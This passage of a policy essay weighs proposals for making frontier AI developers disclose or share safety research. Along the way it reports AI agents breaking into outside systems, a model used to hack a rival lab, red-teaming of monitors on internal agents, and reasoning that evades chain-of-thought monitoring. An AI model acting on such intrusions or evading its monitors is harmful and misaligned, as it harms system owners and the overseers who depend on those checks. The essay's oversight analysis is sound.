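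The Biden administration's draft rule shows that a government can publish its rules while keeping companies' submissions confidential. Anyone could read the computing threshold, the topics of BIS's questions and the deadlines for answering, but competitors could not read the answers. De Mooy gives the older example of encryption export controls, where the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but classified its assessment methods. A small developer could then work out whether the rules applied to it without a contact at the White House.

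Secrecy also limits what the government can enforce. Federal agencies must publish their general rules, and they usually can't penalise someone for breaking an unpublished rule unless that person actually knew its terms. The companies at the August meeting may have known the terms, but a start-up that wasn't invited could not have.

Submitting research to an agency that publishes nothing can still benefit the public if the agency acts on what it learns. An official who discovers that a model can explain how to make a pathogen might persuade the developer to fix it before release, and the public would be safer without hearing about it. But outsiders can't tell whether a silent agency is acting on the research or filing it unread, as EPA did for years with thousands of chemical notices. Customers also can't protect themselves from dangers the agency doesn't disclose. Similarly, American doctors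 kept prescribing paroxetine to adolescents after the FDA had privately accepted that a major trial had failed.

The government seems to be moving towards publishing less about its reviews of AI models. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its assessments. De Mooy argues that officials should at least publish how many models they reviewed each year, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and give prompt notice and a reason whenever they restrict a model. An annual report could state, for example, that officials had reviewed 20 models in an average of 18 days and asked for changes to three, without revealing test questions or trade secrets. If officials asked for no changes for several years, people could reasonably question whether the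 reviews were worth the effort.

For dangerous results, even a short public notice might reveal too much. Members of Congress could see the details instead, since they can receive classified information and change the law. One bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. De Mooy would go further to keep agencies reporting. If they repeatedly failed to report, their authority to review models would expire unless Congress renewed it.

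## Proposals to make AI developers share safety research

American officials have asked AI developers for test results, incident records and early access to models, mostly for the government's own use. Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed much wider sharing. Their proposals range from requiring a short public announcement to making nearly everything a developer learns public.

### Announcing a dangerous ability

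A government could require a developer to reveal what its model can do but not how it achieved this. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested this in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The public would be told when a developer first observed a major new capability in a model, as defined in the developer's own safety framework. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

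Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, but they agreed that a company could currently build a world-changing AI system almost entirely in secret. They argued that the public can't sensibly debate how to regulate systems it doesn't know exist. They also wanted companies to publish redacted *safety cases*, which explain why a model won't cause a catastrophe. Regulators wouldn't have to approve them, but outside scientists could check them for mistakes.

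An announcement like this discloses that a hazard was found without giving competitors a method to copy. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it disclosed, before releasing its Mythos model, that the model's hacking ability had jumped sharply, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The proposal's weakness is that each developer decides what counts as a major capability. A company with a vague safety framework or very high thresholds would have little to announce.

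### Reports on models used inside the company

OpenAI was running agents for its own purposes when they broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, so a rule about released models would not have covered them. Companies also use AI to build AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that by September 2026 Anthropic was saying that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development.

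Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to report on their use of AI to develop new models. Its October 2026 framework would give the federal government a closer look at this use, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The group had described a detailed mechanism in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). It adapts the rules for publicly traded companies, which must file quarterly reports and announce major events promptly. A frontier developer would send the government a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research.

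Developers would mostly report things an inspector could check, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use to do research autonomously and the share of that work that a person reviews. If a developer's AI systems made 1,000 changes to its training code in a week and staff read 50 of them, the report would show a review rate of 5%, and officials could ask why the developer thought that was enough.

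Americans for Responsible Innovation gives three reasons for singling out automated research. It could speed up every other danger, from hacking to biological weapons, and models could eventually improve faster than officials can update their standards. Humans also oversee less of the research as AI does more of it, so reporting will be harder to establish later. Finally, experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress or stall, and the companies that hold the evidence have reasons to keep it private.

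The group would exempt trade secrets from public-records requests and limit its published summaries to safety, testing and oversight. It also promises that no developer would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. This promise should weaken developers' incentive to avoid looking for problems but can't remove it, because an alarming report could still lead to an inspection and stricter reporting duties.

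Other proposals would give the public more information. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes that companies publicly share information on trends and risks in research automation. According to MINT's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely called in TIME for companies to publicly disclose all models they use internally.

Charnock and colleagues list the questions that a report on internal models should answer. Their priorities are:

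- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and what it plans to do about them
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it uses on the internal models
- what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

They would put broad answers in a public report and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that outsiders would find it hard to check whether a report was true.

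### Letting outsiders use unreleased models

Outsiders can check more of a company's claims if they can use its model. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models. According to Charnock and colleagues, a METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The companies agreed to all of this voluntarily, so a developer with more to hide could have refused.

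The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, has separate provisions on disclosure and audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would require each frontier developer to hire an outside auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as whether the company followed them. Companies would apparently not have to take the auditors' advice.

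A law could also make developers open their internal models to competitors. If Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at AI research, Google's researchers could use it too. They would be well qualified to find its faults and would have a strong incentive to report them. Anthropic would gain less from building the model, which might slow the race to automate research. But in the short run the rule would help companies that had fallen behind, so AI progress could speed up before it slowed down. A regulator would have to stop developers from charging their rivals absurd prices or giving them a weakened version.

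### Publishing nearly everything

The broadest proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group Kokotajlo co-founded. Its plan, AI 2040, assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit AI development and verify what happens in each other's data centres. Under the plan's "total research transparency", the public would see nearly all algorithms, code, experiments and training runs almost immediately.

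Companies would train new models only in special research data centres, which would keep two databases. One, which no human could read, would hold model weights, some training data and some technical settings. The other would hold everything else, including code and the written reasoning of AI systems. Anyone could request information from it, and a public website would keep a copy of every answer. Anyone could also buy computing time in the data centres and experiment on partly trained models.

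To protect model weights from theft, each data centre would limit its outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. A trillion-parameter model's weights might take up two terabytes, so a thief who managed to use the full allowance would need about 23 days to copy them. Everything the thief sent would also appear in the public record.

The group's main argument for publishing so much is that governments will otherwise regulate badly. Officials would have to get technical advice from employees of the companies they regulate, because nobody else would have the latest evidence. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could criticise a safety case too. The group also thinks publication would make it much harder to abuse power, for example by secretly training a model to be loyal to a company's chief executive.

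Total transparency would also change what companies want to invent. Many researchers worry about models that reason in a form humans can't read, because such models would defeat chain-of-thought monitoring. A company might develop one anyway for fear that a competitor will do it first. If every competitor immediately received the technique, the company would give up a useful safeguard for almost no advantage.

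### Compulsory licences

Of these proposals, only total transparency would do much to spread safety methods. Announcements reveal what models can do, reports mostly go to the government, and auditors would normally have to keep a company's methods confidential. Sharing these methods would make more models safer, but the companies sharing them would lose a competitive advantage.

Two American laws have provisions for making patent owners share their inventions. Since 1970, the Clean Air Act has let a federal court make a patent owner license an invention that another company needs to meet certain emission standards. The attorney general must first find that there is no reasonable alternative and that the lack of a license may substantially reduce competition. The court then sets reasonable terms. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the Atomic Energy Commission declare an important nuclear patent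 "affected with the public interest" and license it to others for a reasonable royalty. That power covers only patents with applications filed before September 1979.

Neither power seems to have ever led to a compulsory licence. Some owners may have agreed terms to avoid one, or companies may have found other ways to comply. Congress accepted the principle by passing these laws, but their record doesn't show whether it works.

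Better evidence comes from the First World War, when the United States seized German chemical patents and licensed them to American companies. The economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found in 2012 that American patenting then rose by about 20% in the affected fields. But American companies took years to make some German dyes, because the patents left out practical knowledge they needed.

That problem would be much worse with a trade secret. Competitors can already read a patent, so they need only permission to use it. With a secret, a court would have to make the owner hand over the knowledge and perhaps make its engineers explain it. A court can also cancel a patent licence later, but competitors would keep what they had learned from a disclosed secret.

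### Would anyone still invent safety methods?

In this invented example, Hazel is one of five AI developers. It is considering spending $50 million to develop a method that stops agents from breaking into other people's computer systems. The method would save Hazel $40 million in accidents and legal claims. If no other developer had it, Hazel would also earn $30 million from customers who want safer agents. Each of its four rivals would save $25 million by using the method.

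| Rule | Hazel's profit or loss | Does Hazel develop the method? | Developers using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel may keep it secret | $20 million profit | Yes | 1 |
| Hazel must share it for free | $10 million loss | No | 0 |
| Hazel must share it, and each rival pays $10 million | $30 million profit | Yes | 5 |

Free sharing produces the worst result, because Hazel loses the extra sales and its own savings don't cover the cost. A payment of more than $2.5 million from each rival would make the project worthwhile again. Above $7.5 million, Hazel would earn more by sharing the method than by keeping it secret.

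Requiring rivals to pay for a method can even lead a developer to fund research it would reject if it planned to keep the results secret. If the project had only a 50% chance of success, a secret method would be worth $35 million to Hazel on average, so Hazel wouldn't spend $50 million on the project. If each rival had to pay $20 million for a successful method, the average return would be $60 million, and Hazel would go ahead.

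If Hazel had already developed the method, an unexpected order to share it for free would save its rivals $100 million and cost Hazel $30 million in sales. A government would be tempted to issue such an order, particularly in an emergency, but all five developers would then expect similar orders and invest less in their next safety methods.

American carmakers shared a kind of safety method in 1955, when they agreed to license their pollution-control patents to each other without royalties. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had conspired to delay these controls, and they settled without admitting it. The alleged conspiracy went beyond sharing patents, so the case doesn't prove that free sharing caused a delay. But the agreement meant that no carmaker could gain much by inventing a better device than the others.

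Taxpayers, rather than rival companies, could pay developers to share their research. In 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25% tax credit for companies that increased their spending on AI security research and published the findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The credit would be worth at most $12.5 million on Hazel's project. Hazel would keep its method secret rather than give up $30 million in sales for that amount. A voluntary credit of this size would mostly pay for research with little competitive value. If Hazel were required to publish, the full credit would turn its $10 million loss into a $2.5 million profit.

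Total research transparency has no system of payment between competitors. The AI Futures Project concedes that the plan might discourage companies from doing research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, because they could not hide the results. The group's argument about unreadable reasoning also applies to safety methods, since a company gains little by inventing something its competitors get immediately. However, the plan would let many more outsiders do safety research on the latest models. They could do projects that universities and nonprofits can afford, but a $50 million project would probably need public money.

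### Foreign rivals and thieves

Publication would also give a safety method to foreign companies, which would be unlikely to pay for it. The AI Futures Project accepts that its plan would help secret AI projects. It very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% if auditors in secure data centres release redacted reports, and 14% if researchers can't leave or send information out. The group says its members aren't security experts and invites better forecasts. It recommends total transparency because it considers bad regulation a bigger danger than secret projects. It would reduce the damage from leaks mainly by limiting the development of new algorithms.

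Recent events suggest that AI companies struggle to keep secrets anyway. In September 2026, security researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to hack into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets, according to Hashim and colleagues. Hashim and Irwin report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that in October OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested. But publication would give everyone the secrets that a break-in gives to one intruder. These cases support spending more on security at least as strongly as they support openness.

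The objection is weaker for safety methods than for other research. If a Chinese developer adopted Hazel's method, its agents would be less likely to break into American computers. A cheaper way to train models would bring Americans no such benefit. Total transparency would require developers to publish both, so it makes little sense for one country to adopt it alone.

### Methods that also make models more capable

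Some safety methods also improve AI products. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI systems do what people want. It also helped turn unreliable text generators into products like ChatGPT, so an early order to share it would have given competitors a commercial breakthrough.

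Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour, from safeguards, which catch specific violations. They think that disclosing alignment practices generally won't reveal particular vulnerabilities, whereas details of a safeguard could help someone get around it. Alignment practices, including human feedback, also seem more likely than safeguards to make a model more useful, so the methods that are safest to publish may be the most commercially valuable to their owners.

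When deciding which safety methods developers must share, a regulator could ask whether a company that didn't care about safety would still want each one. Such a company would want to train its models on human feedback because customers like the results, so sharing that method would speed up AI development generally. The company would have little use for a filter that only blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter is therefore a better candidate for compulsory sharing, but its details should go to other developers in confidence so that attackers can't study them.

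### A faster race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined several kinds of openness in a 2017 article, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the long term, he worried that publishing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities would narrow the gap between competitors. A developer with a one-year lead can spend six months making its model safer and still finish first. If openness cut that lead to one month, the developer would lose the race by spending the same six months on safety. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and developers' goals was more likely to benefit both present and future generations.

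This analysis supports sharing safety methods but counts against publishing every algorithm. It also casts doubt on announcing new capabilities publicly, since that could make other companies hurry. Charnock and colleagues have a similar worry about figures showing that a company has moved much more computing power to internal research, which they would share only in confidence with regulators or trusted outsiders.

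The AI 2040 plan has two answers to this objection. The American and Chinese governments would limit the pace of progress directly, and companies would have less reason to race for algorithms they would have to share. The second answer is plausible but not enough by itself, because lagging companies could still use the published algorithms to catch up. Total transparency therefore depends heavily on the agreement between the two governments.

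Slowing the race may also require some openness. In *Import AI 468*, his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) discusses a paper called *Racing to Ruin* and concludes that any slowdown would need companies to share information about the state of their AI development, along with tools to verify it, much as nuclear arms control does. This is compatible with Bostrom's concern, because companies need to know how fast their rivals are moving to trust an agreement, but not what techniques they use.

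### Degrees of disclosure

*Graded disclosure* means releasing different parts of the same research to different people or at different times. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels:

| Level | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, testing tools and overall results |
| Public with redactions | The same material without model weights, dangerous prompts or details of attacks |
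| Controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted researchers who agree to conditions |
| Delayed release | An explanation now, and the material once the risk has fallen |

A developer can combine these levels. If it found a prompt that defeated its biological-weapons filter, it could immediately publish how often the prompt worked, show the prompt to vetted researchers, and release it publicly after fixing the filter.

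Navaie would have a committee that includes the lead researcher and an independent safety reviewer decide what to withhold. Its members would have to record who could misuse the material, how much harm that might cause, whether redaction would be enough, which level they chose and when they will reconsider. They would sign a public notice that material has been withheld, and anyone could appeal to a new committee. Navaie intends the system for journals, funders and laboratories to adopt voluntarily, but a law could use the same procedure to check companies' redactions.

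Vetted access would help with a weakness in safety research. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none whose main claim had been independently replicated, audited by outsiders or tested by external attack. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and one person did all the coding, but the result suggests that independent checks are uncommon.

Navaie's model is the drug industry, where companies can publish trial plans and side effects without publishing how to make the drug. Hazel could likewise publish evidence that its method works and keep the method secret. Customers would know which agents were safer, but the other four developers' agents would be no safer than before.

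To reach those developers, the controlled level would have to include competitors. Their safety engineers could study the method on a secure system and use it only under licence, for a fee set by an arbitrator, as in the pesticide scheme. But the engineers would remember what they learned. The AI Futures Project expects researchers who leave secure data centres to be the main source of leaks, because people can often memorise an algorithm. Supervised access would therefore work better for methods that take a lot of data or engineering to copy than for methods that someone can explain in a sentence.
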